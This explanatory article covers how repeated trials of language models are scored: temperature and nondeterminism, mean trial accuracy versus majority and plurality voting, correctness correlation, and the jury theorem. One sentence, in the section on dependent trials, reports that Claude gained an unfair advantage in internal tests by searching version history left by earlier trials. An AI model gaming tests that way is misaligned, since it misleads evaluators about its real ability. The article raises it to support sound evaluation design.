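# Mean trial accuracy and majority-vote accuracy in repeated tests of language models

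## Why one model gives several scores on the same test

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Developers, customers and researchers compare these models using tests made up of questions, cases or tasks with known correct answers. Each item in a test is called a scenario, and each attempt at it is called a trial. When a test has one trial per scenario, the score is the share of scenarios the model got right. That score can change when someone repeats the test, because the same model with the same settings can answer a scenario correctly on one trial and incorrectly on the next.

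Testers often run several trials per scenario and must then decide how to summarize the results. Mean trial accuracy is the share of all trials that are correct. Majority-vote accuracy is the share of scenarios in which the trials' most common answer is correct. The two scores can differ even though they come from the same answers, and readers who confuse them can misjudge how often the model will be right when asked once.

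### How a model draws its answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula (the softmax) turns the logits into probabilities, and the software picks a token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. A setting named temperature governs how strongly the draw favours the leading tokens. For logits y and temperature T, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, give the probability of token i as

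pᵢ = exp(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T)

Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, with logits 2 and 1. The token with the higher logit has a probability of 0.73 at T = 1, 0.62 at T = 2, and 0.88 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, its probability approaches 1. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

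Each token depends on the text before it, so a single unlikely token can change the rest of the response. One different word early in a calculation may lead to a different method and a different final answer.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, measured how much a model's overall score varies between runs. They ran Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small model with publicly available weights, 128 times at temperature 1 on the 164 programming tasks of the HumanEval test. It averaged 48.2%, and its best and worst runs were 27.4 percentage points apart. On 3,000 multiple-choice scenarios, over 32 runs, the gap was only 2.1 points. Song and colleagues attributed the smaller gap to the limited choice of answers, though a larger test and fewer runs would also shrink it.

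The same model scored 67.7% on HumanEval with greedy decoding, almost twenty points above its average at temperature 1. Temperature therefore changes how often the model is right, as well as adding or removing noise, so a score applies only to the model with the settings used in the test.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Models that run on a provider's servers often produce different text for the same scenario under greedy decoding, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that setting the temperature to zero made ChatGPT's programs more repeatable, but not fully so, and described the cause as still controversial.

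Atil and colleagues later measured the effect on accuracy by running five hosted models ten times on each of eight tasks, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed (the number that starts the random-number generator). On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. GPT-4o gave the same final answer in all ten runs for only half of 100 college-mathematics questions, and its wording never matched across all ten. On a logic task, its final answers agreed across all ten runs for 99.6% of questions, though its wording agreed for only 36.8%.

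A model's wording can vary between runs without changing its score. In the coding experiments of *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 produced 6 to 11 distinct versions of the code per experiment at temperature zero, and every version was correct.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In an extreme example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every step. Small differences in the results are usually harmless, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one ranks first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues,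 2025) reports a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word in each run, and the two texts diverged from that point.

Researchers have disagreed about why the order of addition changes from one trial to the next. A common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also gave, is that parallel parts of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab objected that repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives results identical to the last bit. It attributes the changes to batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the software splits up its sums differently depending on the number of requests in the batch, which varies with traffic. When a tester sends the same scenario twice, the two batches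 may differ in size, which can change the rounding.

The company's experiment supports this well, though it tested only one prompt on one model. The company asked a large open-weight model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct texts. The texts were all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The company then substituted routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. Consistent with this, Atil and colleagues got identical outputs from repeated runs of a small Llama model on their own GPUs without the usual optimisations for speed.

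Hardware can also change a model's score. Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For a small reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. The variation disappeared when they used 32-bit arithmetic instead of the common 16-bit format.

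Testers who use a model through a hosted interface can seldom apply such remedies, and *GYROval* (2026) notes that these interfaces currently offer no guarantee of identical outputs. Speed is part of the reason. In a trial by Thinking Machines Lab, a job that took 26 seconds with standard software took 42 with the batch-proof routines, even after some tuning. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, treats temperature zero as deterministic for reporting purposes, on the grounds that only a few nearly tied items still vary. That assumption may be fair for short answers but is riskier for long ones, since Atil and colleagues found that instability rises with output length.

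### The table of trials and its two scores

*Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) sets out a simple model of the variation in right and wrong answers, whatever its source. Every scenario has a success probability, q, the chance that one trial on it is correct. q is near 1 for easy scenarios, near 0 for those the model almost always fails, and somewhere in between for many others. The tester can't observe q directly, but has a table of results with n rows, one for each scenario, and K columns, one for each complete run through the test. Each cell holds 1 if the trial was correct and 0 if it was not.

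Each row's average estimates that scenario's q, and each column's average is the accuracy of a single run. The average of all n × K cells is mean trial accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues prove is an unbiased estimate of the average q across the kind of scenarios the test samples.

In a simple example, a test has 20 scenarios, with 5 trials on each. Every scenario has only two possible answers, such as "approve" and "refuse", so all wrong trials on a scenario give the same answer.

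| Number of scenarios | Correct trials on each, out of 5 | Correct trials in all | Scenarios the vote gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **20** | | **74 of 100** | **14 of 20** |

Mean trial accuracy is 74% and majority-vote accuracy is 70%. Both are calculated from the same 100 answers, and the difference comes entirely from the eight scenarios with mixed results. In four of them, four out of five trials were correct, so the majority vote counts a total of 4 wrong trials as correct. In the other four, only two out of five were correct, so the vote counts a total of 8 correct trials as wrong, for a net loss of 4 in 100.

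Other summaries of this table differ even more. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes two that are common in tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. In the example, 18 scenarios have at least one correct trial and 10 have five, so the model's score could also be reported as 90% or 50%. A single run of the test would produce only one column, whose accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on how many of the mixed scenarios the model got right in that run.

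The scores of 74% and 70% estimate different things, so more data need not bring them together. Mean trial accuracy estimates the average of q. Majority-vote accuracy estimates how often a vote among k trials is correct, and voting raises the chance of a correct result on some scenarios and lowers it on others. Suppose the shares in the table were the true success probabilities: 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0. (Five trials are too few to establish that. A scenario with a q of 0.6 yields two or fewer correct trials out of five almost a third of the time.) With 1,001 trials on every scenario, mean trial accuracy would be close to 74%, while a vote among all 1,001 would almost certainly be right on the first fourteen scenarios and wrong on the other six, leaving a gap of about four points.

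Mean trial accuracy and majority-vote accuracy are guaranteed to agree only if every q is 0 or 1, because then all trials on a scenario have the same outcome and voting doesn't change it. Otherwise majority-vote accuracy also depends on k, the number of trials in the vote, so it means little unless k is reported.

### When trials are not independent

The model of Zhang and colleagues assumes that, given q, the trials on a scenario are independent, like tosses of one biased coin. A correct first trial makes a correct second trial more likely only to someone who doesn't already know q, because it is evidence that the scenario has a high q.

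Cached answers violate the assumption that trials are independent. If the testing software or the provider stores the first reply to a request and returns it whenever the request is repeated, five trials will all contain the same answers. Each question is then marked right every time or wrong every time, and the model looks perfectly consistent.

When an agent is tested repeatedly, one trial can also affect later ones. Anthropic warns that leftover files or exhausted memory can make several trials fail together. Shared state can raise scores too. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the version history left by earlier trials. Anthropic advises starting each trial in a clean environment.

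The model itself may also change during a test. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) point out in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* that some interfaces can update a model automatically. Faults in the service can have a similar effect. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. If such a fault began during a test, the same row would contain trials with different success probabilities, and its average would not reflect the model's accuracy either before or after the fault began.

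Sometimes a disturbance affects a whole run at once. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic, though the company had not measured the effect. There is a stronger hint in the results of Zhang and colleagues, who ran Llama 3.1 8B on the 1,319 school-mathematics scenarios of the GSM8K test, with 50 trials on each at temperature 0.7, and found 18.6 percentage points between the best and worst single runs. If all the trials had been independent, the standard deviation of one run's accuracy could not have exceeded 1.4 points (0.5 divided by the square root of 1,319). The gap is more than thirteen times that, too large for ordinary luck, so something in the serving of the model or in the grading must have affected many scenarios in the same run. Spreading the trials over several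 times and days, as Anthropic recommends for coding tests, helps to average out shared disturbances. Blackwell and colleagues add that testers should record the date, the interface and the exact model version, because otherwise nobody can tell afterwards whether all the runs came from the same system.

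## How a majority vote changes the score

How a majority vote changes a test's score depends on the mix of scenarios. The arithmetic is simplest when the correct answer needs more than half of the trials to win, as it always does when a scenario has two possible answers. With three or more possible answers, the correct one can win with fewer than half of the trials, which complicates the arithmetic.

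### The chance that one vote is right

Take a scenario with success probability q, and suppose its trials are independent. The chance that exactly j of k trials are correct is C(k, j) qʲ (1 − q)ᵏ⁻ʲ, where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j trials out of k. This is the binomial distribution. For odd k, the vote is right when j is at least (k + 1)/2, so its chance of being right is

Pₖ(q) = Σ C(k, j) qʲ (1 − q)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k

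For three trials with q = 0.8, the chance that all three are correct is 0.8³ = 0.512. The chance that exactly two are correct is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. A vote among three is therefore right 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% for a single trial. The same calculation gives these chances for other scenarios and larger votes:

| Success probability q | Vote of 3 | Vote of 5 | Vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
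| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.94 | over 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

Voting favours whichever answer the model gives more often. At q = 0.9, a majority vote over five trials cuts the chance of an error from 10% to under 1%. At q = 0.4, the wrong answer is more common, so the same vote lowers the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 32%.

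As the number of trials grows, the share of correct ones settles close to q, so a very large vote is almost certain to be right if q is above one half and almost certain to be wrong if q is below it. If q is exactly one half, the vote has an even chance of being right. Liu (2026) shows in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* that the chance that a vote of k goes against the model's more common answer is at most exp(−2k(q − ½)²). Because the distance from one half is squared, a scenario half as far away needs about four times as many votes. At q = 0.51, five votes raise the chance of success only to 0.519, and it takes nearly 6,800 votes to reach 0.95.

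An even number of votes can produce a tie. If a coin toss settles ties, a vote of four is exactly as accurate as a vote of three. This is because deleting one of the four votes at random doesn't change the winner of a 3–1 or 4–0 vote, and it turns a 2–2 tie into a 2–1 win for either side with equal chance, just as a coin toss would. If a tester counts ties as failures instead, the score is lower. At q = 0.8, a vote of four would succeed 81.9% of the time instead of 89.6%.

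### Three tests with a mean trial accuracy of 60%

The expected majority-vote accuracy of a whole test is the average of Pₖ(q) over its scenarios. The average of q alone is not enough to work it out. Three imaginary tests with two-answer scenarios show how much room that leaves:

- In the uniform test, every scenario has a q of 0.6.
- In the all-or-nothing test, the model is always right on 60% of the scenarios and always wrong on the other 40%.
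- In the mixed test, half the scenarios have a q of 0.8 and half have a q of 0.4.

A single trial is right 60% of the time in each of them. Majority-vote accuracy, in percent, is as follows:

| Trials in the vote | Uniform test | All-or-nothing test | Mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 64.8 | 60.0 | 62.4 |
| 5 | 68.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| 7 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 62.8 |
| 17 | 80.1 | 60.0 | 59.8 |
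| Limit | 100 | 60.0 | 50.0 |

In the uniform test, all the errors are chance failures on scenarios the model usually gets right, and voting eventually removes them. In the all-or-nothing test, voting has no effect because the model gets each scenario either always right or always wrong. In the mixed test, voting raises accuracy on some scenarios and lowers it on others. The overall score rises slightly, peaks at five votes and then declines. By 17 votes, it is below the accuracy of a single trial.

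The 20-scenario example in the previous section behaves like the mixed test. If the shares in its table are the true success probabilities, a very large vote scores 70%, below the mean trial accuracy of 74%. A fresh vote of five would score 75.2% on average, because it would be right about a third of the time on each of the four scenarios at 0.4. Majority-vote accuracy can therefore be above or below mean trial accuracy on the same test, depending on k.

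### How much three votes can change

The effect of going from one trial to a vote of three has a short formula. Suppose the model has answered once and the tester adds two more trials. They change the result only if both of them go against the first. The chance of a wrong answer followed by two right ones is (1 − q)q², and in that case the vote corrects an error. The chance of a right answer followed by two wrong ones is q(1 − q)², and then the vote introduces an error. The gain is the difference between the two:

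P₃(q) − q = (1 − q)q² − q(1 − q)² = q(1 − q)(2q − 1)

The gain for a whole test is the average of this quantity over its scenarios. In the uniform test, the gain is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points. In the mixed test, the scenarios at 0.8 gain 9.6 points and those at 0.4 lose 4.8, so the average gain is 2.4 points.

The factor q(1 − q) is largest when right and wrong answers are equally common, while 2q − 1 is zero at that point and grows as q approaches 1. Their product peaks at just over 9.6 points when q is about 0.79, and the greatest loss, which is the same size, occurs when q is about 0.21. A vote of three therefore can't raise or lower the expected score of any two-answer test by more than about 9.6 points.

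The disagreement rate gives a tighter limit. It is the chance that exactly one of two trials on the same scenario is correct, averaged over the test. For one scenario this chance is 2q(1 − q), because either trial can be the correct one. The gain from three votes is the average of q(1 − q)(2q − 1). Since 2q − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the gain or loss cannot exceed the average of q(1 − q), which is half the disagreement rate.

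Liu (2026) used this limit in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* to identify a case where voting was hardly worthwhile. Qwen2.5-7B judged whether a sentence answered a question, at a temperature of 0.2. Two trials disagreed on only about 0.6% of scenarios, so three votes could change the score by about 0.3 points at most. After allowing for sampling error, Liu put the largest possible gain at 0.46 points.

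The limit is much less informative when disagreement is common. In the uniform test, two trials disagree 48% of the time, which allows a change of up to 24 points, five times the actual gain. If every q were 0.95, the disagreement rate would be 9.5%, and the actual gain of 4.3 points would be close to the limit of 4.75. A large gain is therefore possible only when trials disagree often, and even then it may not occur. When every q is 0.5, disagreement is at its maximum and voting has no effect.

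### Correctness correlation

Tests with the same mean trial accuracy can have different disagreement rates because they differ in how far success depends on the scenario. Correctness correlation, written ρ, measures this. If μ is the average of q over the scenarios, then

ρ = Var(q) / (μ(1 − μ)) = (average of q² − μ²) / (μ(1 − μ))

The denominator is the variance of a single result, scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, on a scenario picked at random. The numerator is the part of that variance due to differences between scenarios. The rest comes from differences between trials on the same scenario.

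Correctness correlation also equals the chance that a second trial is correct after a correct first trial minus the chance that it is correct after a wrong one. In the mixed test, the average of q² is (0.64 + 0.16)/2 = 0.40, so both of two trials are correct 40% of the time. Since the first trial is correct 60% of the time, the second is correct in 0.40/0.60, or 66.7%, of those cases. After a wrong first trial, the second is correct 50% of the time. The difference is 0.167, which matches the formula's value of 0.04/0.24. In the uniform test, the first trial gives no information about the second, so ρ is 0. In the all-or-nothing test, the two trials are either both correct or both wrong, so ρ is 1.

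The disagreement rate follows from μ and ρ:

disagreement rate = 2μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ)

This gives 48% for the uniform test, 40% for the mixed test and 0% for the all-or-nothing test. At a given mean trial accuracy, a higher correlation means less disagreement and reduces the most that a majority vote of three can change the score.

Two tests with the same mean trial accuracy and correctness correlation can gain different amounts from voting. In one hypothetical test, q is 0.5 on 80% of the scenarios and the model is always right on the other 20%. Its mean trial accuracy is 60% and its correctness correlation is 0.167, as in the mixed test, but voting never changes its score. In another test with the same two values, q is two thirds on 90% of the scenarios and 0 on the rest, and three votes add 6.7 points. Two trials per scenario are enough to estimate μ and ρ, and Liu uses these estimates to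 compute a range for majority-vote accuracy instead of a single value.

### Why a score can rise and then fall

The reasoning behind the three-vote formula works for any odd k. Adding two trials to a vote of k matters only when the vote was one trial away from the opposite result. Write m for (k + 1)/2, the smallest majority. If m − 1 trials were correct, the vote was wrong, and two more correct trials reverse it. If m were correct, the vote was right, and two more wrong trials reverse it. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives

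Pₖ₊₂(q) − Pₖ(q) = C(k, m) (q(1 − q))ᵐ (2q − 1)

Setting k = 1 gives the formula for the gain from three votes. The sign of 2q − 1 doesn't depend on k, so each added pair of trials raises a scenario's majority-vote accuracy if q is above one half and lowers it if q is below. The changes shrink as k grows. At q = 0.8, accuracy rises by 9.6 points from one vote to three, 4.6 from three to five and 2.5 from five to seven.

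Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found diminishing returns from voting when they used language models to check whether AI agents' work met written requirements. Most of the improvement came within three to five votes, and they note that more votes can't correct errors a model makes consistently.

A test's score can change direction as votes are added because the steps shrink at different speeds in different scenarios. Each step includes the factor [q(1 − q)]^m, and q(1 − q) is 0.25 when q is one half and smaller further away. Majority-vote accuracy therefore changes mostly in the first few votes for scenarios with q far from one half, but keeps changing for much longer for those with q near one half.

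In the mixed test, q(1 − q) is 0.16 for the scenarios at 0.8 and 0.24 for those at 0.4. Leaving out the factors that both groups share, the gain at each step is proportional to 0.6 × 0.16ᵐ and the loss to 0.2 × 0.24ᵐ. The ratio of gain to loss is 3 × (2/3)ᵐ:

| Step | m | Gain divided by loss | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 votes | 1 | 2.00 | rises |
| 3 to 5 votes | 2 | 1.33 | rises |
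| 5 to 7 votes | 3 | 0.89 | falls |
| 7 to 9 votes | 4 | 0.59 | falls |

The ratio keeps shrinking as votes are added, so the score never recovers. With five votes, the scenarios with a per-trial accuracy of 0.8 already reach 94% and can gain at most 6 more points, while those at 0.4 are at 32% and can still lose up to 32 points.

The score can also fall at first and then rise as the number of votes grows. In one of Liu's examples, about a fifth of the scenarios have a q of 0.2, another fifth have a q of 0.6, and the model is always right on the rest. A single trial is right 75% of the time. The score drops to 73.8% at five votes, then rises toward 79.2%. A tester who stopped at five votes would conclude that voting lowers this model's score, although a large enough vote would raise it.

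Majority-vote accuracy with a few votes is sometimes a poor guide to accuracy with many. Liu describes a test in which the model is always right on 49% of the scenarios and has a q of 0.51 on the remaining 51%. The score rises only from 75% to 75.4% at five votes, but its limit is 100%. An all-or-nothing test with a mean of 75% would score almost the same at five votes but would stay at 75% for any number of votes. Liu proves that majority-vote accuracy at any fixed set of vote sizes cannot determine the limit without some assumption about how q is distributed. With enough groups of scenarios, the score can even change direction infinitely often, though the changes shrink enough to total no more than 50 points.

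Liu also gives a condition under which the score never falls: at every distance from one half, at least as many scenarios have a q above one half as below it. A scenario with a q of 0.8 and one with a q of 0.2 average exactly 50% at every vote size, because voting raises one by as much as it lowers the other. Such pairs don't affect the shape of the curve, and under Liu's condition the scenarios left unpaired are all ones that improve with voting. The mixed test fails this condition because its scenarios at 0.4 have no counterparts at 0.6.

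### The rise and fall in GPT-3.5's answers

Before Liu worked out the general theory, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) showed in *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* that adding votes can first raise a score and then lower it. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, multiple-choice questions from three subjects of the MMLU test and took votes among up to 1,000 answers at temperature 0.7. As they added votes, accuracy rose and then fell in college mathematics and business ethics, but kept rising in college chemistry.

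To explain the difference, Chen and colleagues labelled a question "easy" if a vote of 1,000 got it right and "hard" if it didn't. Of the mathematics questions, 58% were hard. More votes raised accuracy on the easy questions and lowered it on the hard ones in all three subjects, including chemistry, where the gains outweighed the losses. The labelling partly guarantees this result, because it fixes both groups' accuracy at 1,000 votes. But the mixture of easy and hard questions also explains why the combined score peaks, which the labelling alone doesn't guarantee.

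For a test with two groups of two-answer scenarios, Chen and colleagues also derived the best number of votes. If a share α of the scenarios has a success probability q₁ above one half, and the rest have q₂ below it, the peak is near

k* = 2 × ln[α(2q₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2q₂))] / ln[q₂(1 − q₂) / (q₁(1 − q₁))]

The formula finds the number of votes at which the gain and the loss from adding more are equal. For the mixed test it gives 5.4, close to the actual peak at five. In simulations with 15 combinations of α, q₁ and q₂, the predicted best number of votes matched the observed one every time. The best number ranged from 1 to 30, so no single number suits every test.

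Their theorem on when a score rises and then falls is unreliable, though. Its printed conditions wrongly predict a steady rise for the mixed test. The proof assumes that q(1 − q) is larger for the easy group whenever q₁ + q₂ > 1, but it is smaller (0.16 against 0.24 in the mixed test). The formula in both papers for a step from k to k + 2 votes gives the right answer.

A tester who could tell easy scenarios from hard ones in advance could use majority voting only on the easy ones. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each question was hard for the voting system. On the mathematics questions, GPT-4 was right 65.7% of the time and GPT-3.5 58.6%, compared with 57.6% for calling every question hard.

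### Why Condorcet's jury theorem does not cover a whole test

Condorcet published the best-known argument for majority voting, his jury theorem, in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses between two alternatives, one of which is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, and that each has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right increases with the size of the group (counting odd sizes only) and approaches certainty.

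The theorem applies to repeated trials on one scenario with a q above one half. It also covers the uniform test, where every scenario has a q of 0.6. It does not extend to every test with a mean trial accuracy of 60%, even though a randomly chosen trial on such a test is more likely to be right than wrong. Under a large majority vote, the all-or-nothing test stays at 60% and the mixed test falls to 50%.

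The mistake is to assume that the trials are independent. For a scenario picked at random from the mixed test, each trial has a 60% chance of success. But all the trials in a vote concern the same scenario, so if the first is correct, the chance that the second is correct rises to 66.7%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem among human voters. Jurors who never speak to one another still hear the same witnesses, and a convincing liar can mislead them all, which makes their votes correlated.

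Considering each scenario separately makes the trials independent, but the theorem's other assumption must then hold for every scenario, and it fails for those at 0.4. The encyclopedia describes this as a general dilemma. Votes are independent only when the analysis accounts for everything the voters share, such as misleading evidence, and some of those shared circumstances make each voter more likely to be wrong than right. Versions of the theorem for voters of unequal ability don't solve the problem, because the chance of success varies between scenarios, not between trials on the same scenario.

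A later result, the competence-sensitive jury theorem, fits a test with varied scenarios better. It allows the voters' chance of being right to fall below one half in some circumstances, as long as it is above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below by that amount. This is the same as Liu's condition for a score that never falls. Under this condition, larger groups are more reliable, but they don't approach certainty unless the voters are more likely to be right than wrong in all circumstances.

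For a test of two-answer scenarios, the limit of majority-vote accuracy is the share of scenarios with a q above one half, plus half the share with a q of exactly one half. Liu proves that this holds whether or not the score rises steadily. The limit doesn't depend on how far q is above one half, so a q of 0.51 counts as much as a q of 1. Mean trial accuracy therefore restricts the limit only loosely. With a mean of 60%, the limit can be as high as 100%, as in the uniform test. It can also be only just above 20%, if the model is always right on slightly more than 20% of the scenarios and q is a little below one half on the rest. With a mean of 90%, the limit must be above 80%.

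## Votes among more than two answers

With three or more possible answers, the correct one needs only a plurality to win a vote, meaning more votes than any other single answer, and 40% or even 30% of the trials can be enough. The success probability q alone therefore no longer determines the outcome of a large vote, which also depends on how the wrong trials divide among the wrong answers, and above all on how common the most frequent wrong answer is.

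### Two scenarios with a success probability of 40%

Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time in each of two scenarios. In the scattered scenario, three wrong answers come up 20% of the time each. In the concentrated scenario, one wrong answer comes up 45% of the time and another 15%. Mean trial accuracy is 40% in both. If a random draw settles ties, a plurality vote is correct this often, in percent:

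| Trials in the vote | Scattered (20, 20, 20) | Concentrated (45, 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 44.8 | 40.6 |
| 5 | 50.9 | 41.5 |
| 7 | 55.9 | 41.9 |
| 101 | about 99 | about 29 |
| 1,001 | over 99.9 | about 4 |
| Limit | 100 | 0 |

With three votes in the scattered scenario, the correct answer wins outright when at least two trials are correct, which happens 35.2% of the time by the binomial formula in the previous section. Exactly one trial is correct 43.2% of the time. In two thirds of those cases, the other two trials give different wrong answers, and the correct answer wins a third of the resulting three-way ties. These wins add 9.6 percentage points, raising majority-vote accuracy to 44.8%.

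In a large vote in the scattered scenario, the correct answer almost always wins because it gets about 40% of the trials and each rival gets about 20%. In the concentrated scenario, it almost always loses because it gets about 40% and the leading rival gets about 45%, although a five-point lead takes many trials to show reliably.

Accuracy in the concentrated scenario rises slightly before it falls, a pattern that would require a mixture of scenarios if there were only two answers. The 15% answer rarely wins once there are more than a few votes, so the majority is usually one of the two leading answers. Of the trials that give one of those two, 47% are correct (40 out of 85), so the first few votes raise accuracy from 40%. After about seven votes, the rival's lead matters more and accuracy declines.

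If q is above 50%, a large enough vote is still guaranteed to be right. On a question with four options, a q below 25% guarantees that a large enough vote will be wrong, because at least one wrong answer must be more common than the correct one. Between those values, the result depends on whether the most common wrong answer has a higher probability than q. At a q of 40%, that answer's probability could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

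A tester can work out plurality accuracy from a count of every answer, but not from a record of only which trials were right and which were wrong. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives the example of 20 stored trials, 8 of them correct, from which a tester draws 9 at random for a vote. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if all 12 wrong trials gave the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they gave 12 different answers. For four model configurations on SuperGPQA, a large multiple-choice test, right-or-wrong records left a range of possible nine-trial vote accuracies 16 to 33 percentage points wide.

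### The ceiling on plurality accuracy

As the number of votes grows, plurality accuracy on a whole test approaches the share of scenarios whose most likely answer is correct. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the vote settles on the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right. With two answers, the correct one is more likely if q is above one half, which gives the limit in Liu's theorem.

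Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this limit the modal ceiling. They measured it on a public set of answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. The set contains 256 answers, sampled at temperature 0.8, to each of the 500 competition mathematics problems in MATH-500. A single trial was right about 27% of the time. Plurality accuracy reached 45% by about 64 trials and changed little after that.

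The model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the 45% plurality-vote score therefore came from problems on which most trials were wrong but the errors were scattered. Plurality voting raised accuracy by about 18 points from the single-trial figure of 27%. A rule requiring more than half of the votes would have lowered it to a limit of 20%.

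At least one of the 256 trials was correct on 88% of the problems. On roughly 43% of the problems, the model could produce the correct answer but a vote did not select it. When a wrong answer is the most likely one, adding trials makes the correct answer more likely to appear at least once but also more likely to lose the vote. The paper's title refers to this effect on individual problems. The score on the whole test levelled off, whereas GPT-3.5's scores in college mathematics and business ethics fell.

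The ceiling is higher when a model is stronger or the problems are easier. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick found that voting raised accuracy from 77% to 87% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 93% to 97% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, ran two other models nine times on each MATH-500 problem. A wrong answer won the vote on 28.4% of the problems for GPT-4.1 mini and on 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model, these included 6.6% of all problems on which the correct answer had appeared at least once. These shares only approximate the limit, because nine trials are too few to establish the most likely answer when two answers are almost equally likely.

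Voting may help more when a question has more possible answers, because wrong votes can be split among more of them. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025) used at least 80 trials per problem to estimate GPT-OSS-20B's majority-vote accuracy as the number of votes grows without limit. On the AIME 2025 contest, where answers are whole numbers up to 999, accuracy rose from 74.4% for one trial to 90.0% in that limit. On the four-option science questions of GPQA Diamond, it rose from 64.2% to 72.2%. The two tests also differ in subject and difficulty, and AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the answer format.

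Bay and Yearick recommend making the answers more varied instead of adding trials, for example with a higher temperature or different prompts, but they had not tested whether this raises the ceiling on majority-vote accuracy. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that it does: more variety makes it more likely that at least one trial is correct, but it improves a large vote only if the correct answer becomes the most common one. More variety can also stop a correct answer from being the most common.

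### How many trials a lead requires

Let Δ be the probability of the correct answer minus that of its strongest rival. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, prove that when Δ is positive, a vote among n trials is right with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / Δ²

For a lead of 10 percentage points and a 5% chance of error, this comes to 2 × 3.0 / 0.01, or about 600 trials. They also show that with 1/Δ² trials or fewer (here, 100), the vote still has a substantial chance of failing in some cases.

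Δ is squared because the lead and the noise grow at different rates. Count each correct trial as +1, each trial that gives the rival answer as −1, and every other trial as 0. After n trials, the total averages nΔ. Its standard deviation is √(n(p₁ + p₂ − Δ²)), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the correct answer and the rival. The average lead grows in proportion to n and the noise only in proportion to √n. For the correct answer to be ahead of this rival 95% of the time, the average lead must be about 1.645 standard deviations, which requires

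n ≈ 2.7 (p₁ + p₂ − Δ²) / Δ²

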